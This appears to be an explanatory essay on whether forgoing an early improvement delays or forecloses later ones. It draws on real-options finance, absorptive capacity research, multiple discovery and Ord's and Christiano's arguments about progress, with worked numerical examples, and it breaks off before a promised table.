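# Does Skipping an Early Improvement Close Off Later Ones?

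## The question and the ways one step can depend on another

Progress often comes as a sequence of improvements, or steps, each small compared with the whole. Firms replace machines, bacteria pick up useful mutations, and students learn arithmetic and then algebra. To forgo a step is to decline or miss it when it first becomes available, whether or not the chance comes again. Someone who forgoes an early step may lose only that step, may reach all the later ones after a delay, or may never reach some of them. Taking the early step could also be what blocks later ones. Economists have studied these possibilities as path dependence and real options, biologists in experiments on evolving populations, and philosophers in arguments about the long-term future.

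Suppose a printing firm has an ageing press, and its supplier has just released a model that is 10% faster. The trade expects another model in about three years. The owner can buy now or wait for the next one. By waiting, the firm would lose three years of extra output, the value of which is easy to estimate. It is harder to predict how waiting will affect the firm when the next model arrives. The firm may be able to buy it like any other customer. Its operators may need months to learn controls that rivals' operators already know from the previous machine. The supplier may sell the new model only as an upgrade to the old one. Or waiting may turn out to help, because the loan for the first machine would have used up the credit needed for the second.

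Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, modeled this kind of decision mathematically. A firm faces a series of innovations without knowing when the next will arrive or how profitable it will be. Adopting the current one makes the firm better able to profit from later ones. The model produces four strategies. A compulsive firm buys every generation. A leapfrogging firm skips the current one and buys the next. A buy-and-hold firm buys the current one and stops there, and a laggard waits for the next generation to appear and then buys the old one. Each strategy can be the best under some conditions, so skipping an early step is not necessarily a mistake, even though the firm gives up some know-how.

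### What forgoing a step can cost

The smallest loss is the step's own value. The printer goes without the extra 10% for three years, and everything afterwards happens as it would have anyway. A delay means that the same later gains arrive after a longer wait. Foreclosure means that a later gain becomes unreachable, or so expensive that nobody will pursue it.

Delay and foreclosure are easy to confuse at first because the gain is missing in both cases. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the future as a curve of value against time. A delay shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, while other changes stretch or lower it. An event's effect on the curve depends on what would have happened without it. Ord thinks agriculture was probably inevitable, since it arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who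 started early only made it come sooner. Scholars argue more about whether the industrial revolution was inevitable, and the phonetic alphabet appeared just once. By the same test, skipping a step usually causes a delay if someone else will take it soon.

Skipping one improvement differs from having a policy of declining them. Peterson and Fabozzi (2002), in *Capital Budgeting*, compare three firms with identical assets and opportunities. Firm A pays all its earnings to its owners and invests nothing, so it shrinks until it has no assets left. Firm B only replaces worn-out plant. Firm C makes every investment that returns more than its owners could earn elsewhere, and it grows for as long as such investments exist. Firm A shows that a policy of never investing can ruin a firm, but it is not evidence about the effect of skipping one machine, which can be harmless.

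Whether the chance to make the skipped improvement stays open also matters. A printer who does not buy a press this year can usually buy the same press next year, perhaps second-hand. An oil company that does not bid at a government auction of drilling rights may have to buy them from the winner, if the winner will sell.

### Path dependence, lock-in and option value

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives the width of railway track as an example. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used that width for the earliest modern railways. More than half of the world's railway routes now have it, although engineers have mostly favoured a broader track. Each new line benefited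 from matching its neighbours. Track and rolling stock also wear out at different times, so there was never a good time to change one without the other.

Lock-in is a state after which far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. Puffert describes a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur that shows one way this can happen. Some buyers prefer technique A and others technique B, and each buyer gets 2 points of value from having the preferred one. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technique add 1 point to its value for everyone. While the two are close, each buyer follows taste and the market shares vary at random. Once either technique leads by more than twenty adoptions, the lead outweighs the preference, so everyone buys the leader and the lead can only grow. The winner need not be a bad choice. David (2005), whose account of the QWERTY keyboard made path dependence famous, accordingly treats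 path dependence as a separate property from lock-in to an inefficient result, since a process can depend on its history and still reach a good outcome.

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open, beyond the expected value of choosing now. *Project Interactions, Side Costs, and Side Benefits*, a corporate-finance text, gives the example of a patent on an ulcer drug. Producing the drug would cost $500 million and bring in cash flows worth $350 million today, so a firm that had to decide now would refuse. But the patent runs for seventeen years and the estimate of the cash flows is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 25% a year. The owner can wait and invest only if the market improves. A standard option-pricing formula values that right at about $37 million. The drawback of waiting is that it uses up years of patent protection, and once the patent lapses, competitors take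 away the excess profit.

In that case the owner keeps the choice open by waiting. Taking a step can also create new choices, and a firm may sensibly accept a loss on one project to get them. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how the later project relates to the earlier one.

### Four relations between an early step and a later one

Peterson and Fabozzi classify business projects as independent, contingent, complementary or mutually exclusive. The same categories apply to steps in general, with one adjustment.

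Two steps are independent when taking or skipping one doesn't change the value of the other. The printer's new press and new accounting software are probably independent.

An early step is a prerequisite for a later one when the later one cannot go ahead without it. Peterson and Fabozzi imagine a greeting-card company that invents a character, Pippy, and will consider Pippy T-shirts only if the cards catch on. The cards are a prerequisite for the T-shirts, and the company also learns from card sales whether T-shirts are worth making.

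The adjustment concerns complementary projects, where investment in one raises the cash flows of another. For example, new software for a computer mouse may raise sales of the mouse. This definition doesn't specify whether something else could have the same effect. An early step is helpful but replaceable when the later step benefits from it but can proceed without it or with a substitute.

Managers can mistake a helpful step for a prerequisite, and this mistake can determine whether they invest. *Project Interactions, Side Costs, and Side Benefits* gives the example of Disney considering a Spanish-language channel for Mexico that would cost $100 million and bring in cash flows worth $80 million. With the channel running, Disney could expand to all of Latin America at any time in the next ten years for another $150 million. On current estimates, the expansion would also lose money, since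 its cash flows are worth only $100 million. But the option to expand is still worth about $36 million because that estimate may rise. After subtracting the $20 million loss in Mexico, the whole plan is worth about $16 million.

The calculation includes the full $36 million as value added by the Mexican channel, which is correct only if Disney has no other way into Latin America. The text later says that the channel is not a prerequisite, though management might see it as one. If Disney could get half of the option's value another way, the channel would add only $18 million of option value. That would not cover the channel's loss, so Disney should skip it.

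Two steps are mutually exclusive when taking one rules out the other. They may serve the same purpose, as when a building needs only one air-conditioning system and buying one makes another redundant. Limited funds can also make unrelated projects mutually exclusive, since a firm that takes a large project now may have to turn down a better one later. Firms often impose this constraint on themselves. *Project Interactions, Side Costs, and Side Benefits* reports that when Martin and Scott surveyed firms in 1976 on why they rationed capital, 69% cited borrowing limits set by their own management, which can also lift them.

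### Five steps, worked through

Suppose a sequence has five steps and each multiplies output by 1.1. Taking all five multiplies output by 1.1^5, or about 1.61. How much skipping the first step lowers the final output depends on how the later steps relate to it.

| How the first step relates to the others | First step taken | First step skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of them | 1.61 | 1.46 |
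| Helpful but replaceable (without it, each later step gives 1.08) | 1.61 | 1.36 |
| Prerequisite for all of them | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Mutually exclusive with a fifth step worth 1.5 | 1.46 | 2.00 |

The 1.08 is only an illustration; a better substitute would bring the result closer to 1.46, and a worse one closer to 1.00. In the bottom row, the fifth step is larger than the rest, but taking the first step makes the fifth worthless. Taking the first step therefore gives a result of 1.46 (four steps of 1.1), while skipping it gives 2.00 (three steps of 1.1 and one of 1.5).

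The choice matters in that example only because the fifth step multiplies output by more than the others do. If it multiplied output by 1.1 instead of 1.5, both people would end on 1.46. The person choosing will also seldom be certain that the first step ruins the fifth. Taking the first step still gives the higher expected output if the chance of that is below about 27%. At 27%, the expected multiplier from the fifth step falls from 1.5 to 1.36, and the 1.1 from the first step makes up the difference.

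The length of the sequence matters a great deal for prerequisites and very little for independent steps. With fifty steps instead of five, someone who skips one independent step still ends 9% lower than if they had taken it. Someone who skips a step that all the others require ends at 1.00, while someone who takes all fifty ends at 117.

These are end points, and outputs before then can mislead. Suppose one step becomes available each year, all of them independent, and two people both skip the first. Ann never takes it, while Ben goes back for it in year six. Their outputs match for the first five years, at 1.00, 1.10, 1.21, 1.33 and 1.46, so anyone who stopped watching at year five could not tell Ben's delay from Ann's permanent loss. In year six Ann stays at 1.46 and Ben reaches 1.61, the same output as if he had never skipped the step. Over the five years of delay, Ben loses a total of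 about 0.61 of one year's starting output. Ann loses the same amount over those years and another 0.15 every year after.

Looking only at the result can be similarly misleading. A person who declines all five steps ends on 1.00 even when every step is independent, and so does a person who missed a single prerequisite.

### Three views

Writers on skipped steps disagree, roughly, over which of these relations is common. Some hold that early steps are usually needed for later ones. They argue that a firm gains the knowledge to use later inventions, which management scholars call absorptive capacity, by working on earlier ones, so a firm that drops out early may not be able to return. Others hold that skipping a step loses only the benefit of that step, or at worst some time, because most steps have substitutes and most opportunities recur. A third group worries that taking an early gain can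 commit people, equipment or a breeding population to a course that puts better results out of reach, so they think it is sometimes wiser to forgo the gain.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Whether the gap left by a missed gain shrinks, persists or grows depends on how strongly progress compounds, meaning how far the size of each gain depends on the level already reached. Experiments on evolution and the histories of firms and regions that started late offer evidence on whether a blocked route usually has a way round it. It is also unsettled how well people and neural networks can make up a lesson they missed early on, and whether an early gain predicts later ones in an AI program that edits its own code. The question with the highest stakes is when a delay becomes permanent, as it would if a civilisation's values locked in before the missing step arrived.

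## The view that early steps are needed for later ones

The best-known version of this view comes from management research. Firms borrow more of their new ideas than they invent. To borrow an idea, a firm has to recognize its value, understand it, and turn it into something customers will pay for. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave this ability that name and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects, so too little early investment in a field "may foreclose the future development of a technical capability" there.

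The argument begins with how individuals learn. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they better understood the concepts behind it. Firms build up knowledge in a similar way. A company's research and development (R&D) produces inventions, and it also teaches staff enough to read a university paper or a rival's patent and see a use for it. Operating a factory process likewise helps staff judge a proposal to automate it.

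### How a firm gets locked out

Missing early knowledge holds a firm back partly by making it more expensive to reach the same level of competence later. Engineers who spent last year learning a field can follow this year's advances with modest effort. A firm that sat out last year has to teach its engineers both years' material, and the field keeps advancing while they learn. The added cost makes starting late less attractive.

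The other is that the firm doesn't know what it is missing. Firms revise their opinion of a technology as they see partial advances, such as a promising laboratory result. A firm with nobody who understands the field doesn't recognise what these advances mean, so its opinion doesn't change. If that opinion was unfavourable, the firm hires no specialists and fails to recognise the next advance too.

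Cohen and Levinthal call the result lockout. In a quickly moving field, a firm that stops investing may never take up new information again, however valuable the information is. This can hold at any value only if the firm misjudges what the information is worth, because a firm that knew would pay any finite cost of catching up if the return were large enough.

Suppose that entering a new field is worth 60 to any firm. A firm with a small research team can enter for 30, so it gains 30. A firm without one would have to spend 45, so it could still gain 15. But it last looked at the field years ago, when entry seemed to be worth 40, and on that estimate it would lose 5. So it stays out, though a consultant who corrected the estimate could bring it in. If entry cost the firm 70 instead, staying out would be the right decision even with a correct estimate. Someone who sees only that the firm never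 entered can't tell whether a correct estimate would have changed its decision.

A firm's goals can also keep it out. Firms with a lot of expertise, such as Hewlett-Packard and Sony in Cohen and Levinthal's account, actively look for technical opportunities. Firms with little expertise tend to look only when profits or market share disappoint them. They do little research, so they don't know what they could aim for, and their low aims lead them to keep doing little research. Both kinds of firm can survive in the same industry only if competition is fairly mild. In semiconductors, only firms that pursue new technology aggressively appear to survive.

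A firm that has fallen behind could try hiring specialists or buying a company that has them. Cohen and Levinthal think this works only up to a point, because newcomers have to learn the firm's own processes and problems, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. They cite Lee and Allen, who found considerable delays in integrating new technical staff. Unless the field moves faster than newcomers can settle in, this finding suggests only that buying expertise is slow, not that the firm can no longer catch up.

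Some technologies also require little knowledge to use. Cohen and Levinthal expect an innovation that comes fully built into a machine to spread faster than one that requires expertise from the buyer. If using outside knowledge took no special expertise at all, a firm's own research would make no difference to how well it absorbed that knowledge. For example, a printer who can run a new press from the manual loses little by having skipped the previous model.

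### The 1994 model and its critics

Cohen and Levinthal later put the argument into mathematical form in *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm* (1994). They modeled a firm that decides only how much to invest in absorptive capacity, which helps it both exploit outside technology and predict where technology is going. They first studied how a monopolist's investment depends on the firm's past and on uncertainty, and then added the possibility that another firm enters the market.

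Joglekar, Bohl and Hamburg (1997), in *Comments on "Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm"*, objected that the model leaves out an important use of absorptive capacity, defending the firm against a technology developed elsewhere. They also thought that some of its assumptions clashed. For example, the profit calculation seemed inconsistent with the firm's assumed skill at estimating probabilities. Cohen and Levinthal (1997), in their *Reply*, conceded that some of the notation could have been clearer. They defended the monopoly case as a way to capture path-dependent investment, and pointed out that the critics never showed how their own assumptions would change the results.

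*Excess Absorptive Capacity and the Persistence of Monopoly* (2005), by the economist Lars Wiethaus, models absorptive capacity as an established firm's chance of immediately copying a rival's invention. A higher chance defends the firm by discouraging the rival from innovating. If both firms would still make a profit after the copying, a higher chance also gives the established firm a reason to do less research of its own, since it can copy instead.

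So absorptive capacity can make it safer to skip a particular step. Cohen and Levinthal similarly suggest that firms do basic research partly so they can respond quickly after a competitor's breakthrough. On this account, a firm needs to keep up with its field but doesn't need to take every step in it.

In one example, Wiethaus reports that Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, was clearly inferior to Netscape's Navigator in 1995 and 1996. Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on browser software and had the better product by September 1997. Wiethaus concludes that Microsoft evidently had the absorptive capacity to catch up. That may be right, but if researchers infer the capacity from the success, no case could count against the theory. To test it, they would need to measure the capacity before they know who caught up.

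### What the regressions tested

The 1990 article also includes a statistical study, but the study doesn't test lockout. Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that if firms do R&D partly to learn, useful outside knowledge should prompt more R&D when it is hard to absorb. They used figures from 1975 to 1977 on 1,719 business units of 318 firms in American manufacturing. They combined these with a survey in which R&D managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant various sciences and outside sources were to progress in their industry. They assumed basic science takes more expertise to use than applied science because it is less tailored to a firm's needs.

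The results mostly matched their predictions. In one of their estimates, each extra point of relevance for the basic sciences went with R&D spending about 0.19% of sales higher, while each extra point for the applied sciences went with spending about 0.08% of sales lower. The estimated effect was largest for universities, whose work is the least tailored, followed by government laboratories, suppliers of materials and suppliers of equipment, although some of these differences were not statistically significant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms appeared to spend more where rivals' discoveries leaked more easily. This is what one would expect if firms do research partly to make use of the leaks, but it would be surprising if leaks only discouraged research.

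This is reasonable evidence that firms spend on R&D partly to learn, though industries that depend on basic science may also spend more because they have more promising projects. It doesn't show whether firms that leave a field can get back in, because the study compares industries over a single period and doesn't follow individual firms after they leave. About 24% of the firms did no R&D in at least one year, so there were firms to follow. A proper test would track such firms for years alongside similar ones that had kept investing. It would also have to separate firms that couldn't return from firms that had no good reason to. Research on countries and regions that started late comes closer to such a test.

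The article's two industrial examples are suggestive at most. When Monsanto stopped making float-zone silicon, the political economist Robert Reich worried that it had left the technology for good, because "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on". This was a prediction, and the article doesn't report whether Monsanto ever tried to return. Several firms left the calculator industry when electronic devices replaced electromechanical ones. Lockout could explain their exit, but so could the switch itself, which made much of their existing skill worthless.

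Later research was slow to fill the gap. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) reviewed the field in *Absorptive Capacity* and found that studies of the idea were multiplying faster than reliable knowledge about it. They noted that the available data influence which causes of absorptive capacity researchers study.

### Growth options

An early step can also bring the right to make a later investment, which finance scholars call a growth option. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, trace the idea to Miller and Modigliani's 1961 observation that a firm's market value combines the value of the cash its existing assets will produce and the value of its opportunities to grow. In two 1977 papers, one written with Stuart Turnbull, Stewart Myers proposed treating those opportunities as options to buy more productive capacity in the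 future. The right to expand that came with Disney's loss-making Mexican channel is an option of this kind.

Suppose a firm's first product will lose 10, but launching it gives the firm the right to spend 100 on a second product. The second product will be worth either 150 or 60, with equal chances, and the firm will find out which before it has to spend the 100. If it is worth 150, the firm builds it and gains 50. If it is worth 60, the firm doesn't build it and gains nothing. The right is therefore worth 25 on average, which is 15 more than the first product loses, so the first product is worth launching.

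Now suppose the firm could build the second product without the first for 108. It would still gain 42 in the good case, or 21 on average. Building the first product would raise that average to 25, adding only 4. Since the first product loses 10 on its own, the firm should skip it.

The cost of the next-best route therefore limits the value of an early step. If that route costs C, where C is between 100 and 150, the first product adds half of (C − 100), because the firm builds the second product only half the time. Launching the first product and skipping it are equally good when C is 120. The first product adds the full 25 only if C is at least 150, when the other route is no longer worth using. If the other route is slower, C should include the profit lost by waiting.

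The alternative also has to replace any information the early step would have given. Suppose the firm can learn whether the second product is worth 150 or 60 only by launching the first. A firm that skipped the first wouldn't build the second, because it would cost 108 and be worth only 105 on average. The first product is then worth the full 25 again, even though the firm could physically build the second without it. If market research could provide the same information, skipping would be better as long as the research cost less than 6.

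| The firm's situation | Average gain if it launches the first product | Average gain if it skips it |
|---|---|---|
| No other route to the second product | 15 | 0 |
| Another route costs 120 | 15 | 15 |
| Another route costs 108 | 15 | 21 |
| Another route costs 108, but only the first product reveals the second's value | 15 | 0 |

In lockout, lost knowledge makes the later route more expensive and leaves the firm unable to tell whether that route is worth taking.

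### Is a sequence of investments an option?

Levinthal later warned against applying this reasoning too broadly. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that a sequence of investments is not by itself a real option (an option on a business project rather than on a financial asset). In their view, the flexibility comes from being able to abandon the project. If the firm in the example had to build the second product regardless of its value, it would spend 100 to get 105 on average, and that gain of 5 wouldn't cover the loss of 10 on the first product. The other 20 of the 25 comes from being able to abandon the second product.

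A financial option is easier to abandon than a technology project. The option's holder can look up the current price, can't influence it, and faces a fixed expiry date. A manager developing a new technology usually has no such price or date. If the product fails with one group of customers, the manager can propose trying another group or ask for another year to improve it. A failure shows only that the product didn't succeed in that form, in that market and by that date. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". They add that the managers running a project and the executives overseeing it will often disagree about when to stop.

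In the two-product example, suppose the firm goes ahead with the second product in the bad case with probability q, because nobody manages to stop it. The right to build the second product is then worth 25 − 20q. If q is above 0.75, the first product isn't worth launching, even if the firm can't build the second without it.

A firm can protect itself by setting strict goals and deadlines in advance, but it may then discard useful unplanned discoveries. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions that 3M set out to make a strong adhesive and instead got a weak one, which became the basis of Post-it Notes. A rule to end the project if the adhesive proved weak might have prevented that product.

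McGrath and colleagues reply that this focus on abandonment is too narrow. A firm can also change a project's scale or redesign it for another use, and it may sensibly revise its criteria for stopping as it learns. They argue that an investment lacks option value only if it creates no future choices and gives no preferential access to later opportunities. By that definition, few investments would lack option value.

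The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. McGrath and colleagues note that firms keep underperforming investments for longer than the standard rule for valuing projects would suggest, and count this as a sign of options reasoning, since a poor project may recover. But firms that struggle to abandon projects would do the same. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge Reuer and Leiblein's 2000 finding that operating internationally did not limit firms' downside risk, though options theory might have predicted that it would.

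Preferential access is the more useful part of the reply for someone deciding whether to skip a step, because almost any project creates some later choice, and so does keeping the money. The case for an early step is strong only if it opens something that would otherwise be closed or more expensive, so the decision again depends on the difference between 100 and 108.

### Adding stages later

Sonal and colleagues model a firm that must go through stages in order but can choose at the outset how many to prepare for. They call the number of stages the firm has paid to make accessible its "paid scope", which the firm can expand later at a cost. They suggest the same structure could describe an AI lab that has to secure computing capacity and data before it trains a model.

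Their worked example is an oil and gas project with three stages: exploratory drilling, appraisal drilling and development. Each stage costs 10 to carry out and is equally likely to yield 100 or nothing. The firm keeps its best result. If the firm buys access at the start, it pays 10 for one stage, 25 for two or 45 for all three. Later, it can add access to the next stage for 10.

The firm does best by paying for only one stage. Its expected gain is 52.5, compared with 42.5 if it pays for two stages and 25 if it pays for three. The first stage succeeds half the time, in which case any money spent on access to the others would have been wasted. If it fails, the firm adds the second, and if that fails too, the third. On average the firm carries out 1.75 stages, more than the one it originally paid for.

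Past spending still affects what the firm does. Suppose it has completed two stages and its best result so far is worth 70. If it has already paid for access to the third stage, continuing is worth 75 on average, so it continues. If it would have to pay another 10 for access, continuing is worth only 65, so it stops. The firm knows the same things and faces the same odds in both cases. This resembles the cost half of lockout without the ignorance. From that point on, the firm that stops is only 5 worse off than if it had already paid for access.

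The example favors firms that wait, because adding the stages one at a time costs 30 in total, while paying for all three at the start costs 45. Sonal and colleagues say that expanding a plan later usually costs more at the margin. If the price of each added stage rises from 10 and everything else stays the same, starting with one stage remains best until the price passes 30. Above that, paying for two stages at the start is best.

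In this model a firm can postpone preparing for a stage but can never skip the stage, so each stage is a prerequisite for the next by assumption. Biologists have tested that assumption for evolution by removing intermediate steps in digital experiments. In the oil example, postponing can close off later stages if access becomes too expensive. When the firm has found nothing, one more stage is worth 40 on average after the cost of drilling, so the firm will give up once access costs more than that.

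## The view that a skipped step costs only itself or some time

When a firm gives up on an oil field, the oil stays in the ground and another firm may drill for it later. People who hold this view think most skipped improvements similarly remain available for someone else to make. Much of the argument about lockout is compatible with this view, since an industry can keep advancing after some firms drop out.

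### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a bold version of this view, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop.

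If a government funds one field instead of another, the funded field's results come sooner. But Bostrom argues that the neglected capabilities arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or once better instruments and understanding have made the direct route easy. Suppose a hundred chemists would need ten years to find a certain drug today. If nobody tries, in fifty years one chemist with better software might find it in a month.

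The conjecture is about capabilities, so it can hold even if people never replace a poor design. For example, railways could keep Stephenson's track width forever and still carry freight.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would reach it. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though other research continues. The second could happen after a skipped step if the direct route stayed expensive and nobody found another.

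Bostrom supports the conjecture with reasoning rather than data. It would be hard to test because it sets no deadline, so a missing capability may still arrive, and because a defender could dismiss a lasting exception as unimportant or not basic. He also says that the results of reaching every capability may depend on the order in which they come and on the laws and institutions in place at the time. For example, a society that learns to engineer viruses ten years before it learns to make the vaccines may suffer great harm in those years, even though it ends up with both capabilities.

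### Discoveries made more than once

The best-known evidence that someone else will take a step one person skips comes from the history of science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, for example, and Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, so Europe would still have had calculus from Leibniz if Newton had given up mathematics. According to *Social Change*, the psychologist Floyd Allport's analysis of Ogburn's wider theory, Ogburn's explanation was that the existing culture gives inventors their materials and concepts, which makes inventions possible and in fact inevitable.

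The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have been made by other scientists too. When a scientist publishes, others who were close to the same result often drop the project, so only the first scientist's name is on record.

The difficulty with this evidence is that it covers only discoveries that somebody made. Nobody can list the ones that people could have made but didn't, and those may have been harder. Suppose there are 200 possible discoveries and two scientists working independently. Each scientist has a 90% chance of making any one of the 100 easy discoveries and a 10% chance of making any one of the 100 hard ones. On average, the results look like this:

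| | Both scientists make it | Only one makes it | Neither makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy discoveries | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| 100 hard discoveries | 1 | 18 | 81 |
| Total | 82 | 36 | 82 |

A historian would find 118 discoveries, 69% of them made by both scientists. If she assumed all discoveries were equally hard, she would calculate that the two had missed about 4, when they had actually missed 82.

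A defender of the view can reply that skipped steps aren't a random sample either. A person has to know about a step to decline it, and the steps within someone's reach are mostly the easy ones. On average, the first scientist can make 100 of the 200 discoveries, 90 of them easy and 10 hard, and the second scientist will make 82 of those 100. So if the first scientist declines a discovery within reach, the second has an 82% chance of making it, compared with 50% for a discovery picked at random from all 200. The missing discoveries are therefore a serious problem for the claim that all inventions are inevitable, but a smaller one for the claim that someone else will usually take a step that one person declines. The reply is weaker if the person who declines knows something that nobody else does.

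Multiple discovery is also better evidence about whether an advance needs a particular person than about whether it needs an earlier step. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, so it didn't depend on one mathematician. But both could build on Descartes's coordinate geometry, so their case doesn't show that calculus would have come without it. If Ogburn was right that inventors need materials from their culture, a society in which everyone skips an early step may lack what it needs for a later one. The separate origins of agriculture are better evidence that a step can be skipped, because those societies had much less knowledge in common. Late adopters who leapfrog an older technology are also better evidence.

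### Christiano's argument about the pace of progress

Even if everyone takes a step late, the lasting harm may be small. The EA Forum's *Speeding up development* distinguishes actions that speed up developments from what the philosopher Nick Beckstead calls trajectory changes, which include reducing the risk of extinction. In *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014), Paul Christiano argued that faster progress in general mostly changes when things happen and has much less effect on how they turn out.

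Christiano was answering a common argument that because progress has made life much better in the past, more of it should be very good for the future. He agrees that better technology improves life for the people who have it and helps them develop still better technology. But he thinks this process has to run out. At 2% growth a year, output would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, and our galaxy contains only around 10^68 atoms. If humanity lasts a long time, growth will be close to zero for most of that time. People will then live in a "saturated" world, and it will make little difference to them whether their ancestors reached it a century earlier. In his example, replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, and afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

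Delays can still do harm. Christiano thinks the common argument is right about people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. A delay that matters little to people a million years from now could deprive several generations of better medicine.

A commenter objected that the timing of some dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, does not depend on human progress. If one strikes while humanity is still developing, a more advanced society is more likely to survive it. Christiano estimated the combined risk from such dangers, including hostile aliens, at less than 0.01% a year. The commenter answered that this could add up to 10% over a thousand years. Christiano replied that the thousand-year total is the wrong number for judging a one-year delay.

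His reply is easy to check. Suppose the risk is 0.01% a year until technology removes it after 1,000 years. Humanity then has a 90.48% chance of surviving. A one-year delay lowers this to 90.47%. The delay adds one year of risk whether the original wait was a hundred years or ten thousand.

A bigger limitation is that the argument is about a delay to everything at once. Christiano thinks that humanity creates most of its own serious dangers, and that faster progress brings both the dangers and the remedies forward. He thinks it matters much more how fast the remedies come relative to the dangers. But skipping a single improvement usually slows some fields more than others. If an industry skips a safety measure while the dangerous technology keeps advancing, Christiano's argument is no reassurance.

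### Ord's four changes

Ord turns the comparison between delay and lasting harm into a calculation. In his curve of value against time, the height v(t) is the value of humanity per year at time t. If T is the date when humanity ends, the total value of the future is the area under the curve up to that date:

V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt

This assumes that adding up value across years makes sense. Ord also gives a good year in the far future the same weight as a good year now, whereas economists often give the future year less. He then defines four simple ways to improve the curve, each with an opposite.

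| Change | New curve | Effect on the future | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | v(t + d) | Every later level arrives d years sooner | Delay |
| Speed-up | v(gt), where g is above 1 | Progress is g times as fast from now on | Slow-down |
| Gain | v(t) + c | Every year is better by the same amount | Loss |
| Enhancement | kv(t), where k is above 1 | Every year is better by the same proportion | Diminution |

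Skipping a step removes whichever of these changes it would have made. If a research institute declines to develop a new method that another institute would soon develop anyway, the world suffers a delay at most. If nobody else would ever develop it, and it would have made all later research 1% faster, the result is a slow-down. A society that could save a species but lets it die out may suffer a loss, because nobody can bring the species back. If people miss their only chance to adopt better values before their values become permanent, every later year may be worse in proportion, which is a diminution.

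Ord thinks many supposed gains and enhancements would have come later anyway, so skipping them does only temporary harm. The evidence on multiple discovery is relevant to how often such improvements would have come later anyway.

Past growth may not show which change has occurred. Ann, who never took the 10% improvement in the earlier example, was one year behind throughout the first five years and also about 9% lower. These are the same thing while growth is exponential, and Ord notes that an advancement then acts just like an enhancement. They differ once growth stops, because someone who is only a year behind still reaches the same final level, while someone who is permanently 9% lower doesn't.

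### Fixed and progress-driven end dates

The loss from a delay depends on what ends the sequence. Suppose quality of life is 1 in the first year and rises by 1 each year until it reaches 10, for a total of 55. Now suppose people skip the first improvement, repeating the first year before going on as planned.

| | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 55 |
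| Delay, end date fixed | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 46 |
| Delay, end comes after the last stage | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 56 |

If the end date is fixed, the delay lowers the total by 9. Without the improvement, the second year is 1 lower, and so is every year after it. In effect, people get an extra year at level 1 and lose the year at level 10. Ord's general formula for a short delay multiplies the same difference, the final level minus the present level, by the length of the delay.

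If the end comes only after the last stage, people still get all ten stages, and the repeated year adds 1. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by Ord, compares advancing progress in this case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best music sooner but hears one fewer good song. A delay is like playing the first track twice. That does no harm if there is time for the whole album, but a listener who has to leave at a set time will miss the last track.

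The same arithmetic applies to much smaller sequences. A worker whose pay rises every year and who must retire at 65 loses a year at the final salary by starting a year late, and that salary may be several times the starting one. The owner of the uler-drug patent also faces a fixed end date. A student who can take as long as needed to finish a course has no such deadline, unless money or patience runs out.

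In the Forethought essay, Ord lists the death of the sun, an asteroid impact and a supervolcano as ways humanity could end at a date that doesn't depend on progress. Nuclear war, running out of resources too early and the build-up of bureaucracy or decadence may come sooner if progress is faster. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he says he isn't arguing against progress. He objects that the usual case for progress ignores the question.

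Someone unsure which kind of end to expect can weigh the two by their probabilities. In the example, a delay subtracts 9 if the end is fixed and adds 1 if it isn't, so it does harm on average whenever the chance of a fixed end is above 10%. Ord finds this a promising way to rescue the case for progress, since the final years may be much better than present ones.

In a case between these two, each year at the present stage may carry its own risk of catastrophe, which people escape only by moving on. Ord mentions that skipping over such a risk could make an advancement valuable even when progress brings the end closer. A delay can do harm for the same reason. If the repeated year adds 1 but brings a chance h of losing the 55 that would follow, it is worth 1 − 55h, so waiting is harmful when h is above about 1.8%, even though the end date isn't fixed.

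All these sums assume that the repeated year is worth living through. One commenter on the essay thought that the suffering of animals on factory farms currently outweighs the good in human lives, and that progress will end that suffering. If so, repeating the present year makes things worse under either kind of end date.

### If progress reaches a plateau

Christiano expects quality of life to level off eventually, and readers of Ord's work asked how this affects the argument. Suppose the ten-year rise in the example leads to a long plateau at 10, with a fixed end date. The table shows how much value each of Ord's four setbacks would remove. The slow-down makes each of the ten early stages take two years, the loss subtracts 1 from every year, and the diminution subtracts 10%.

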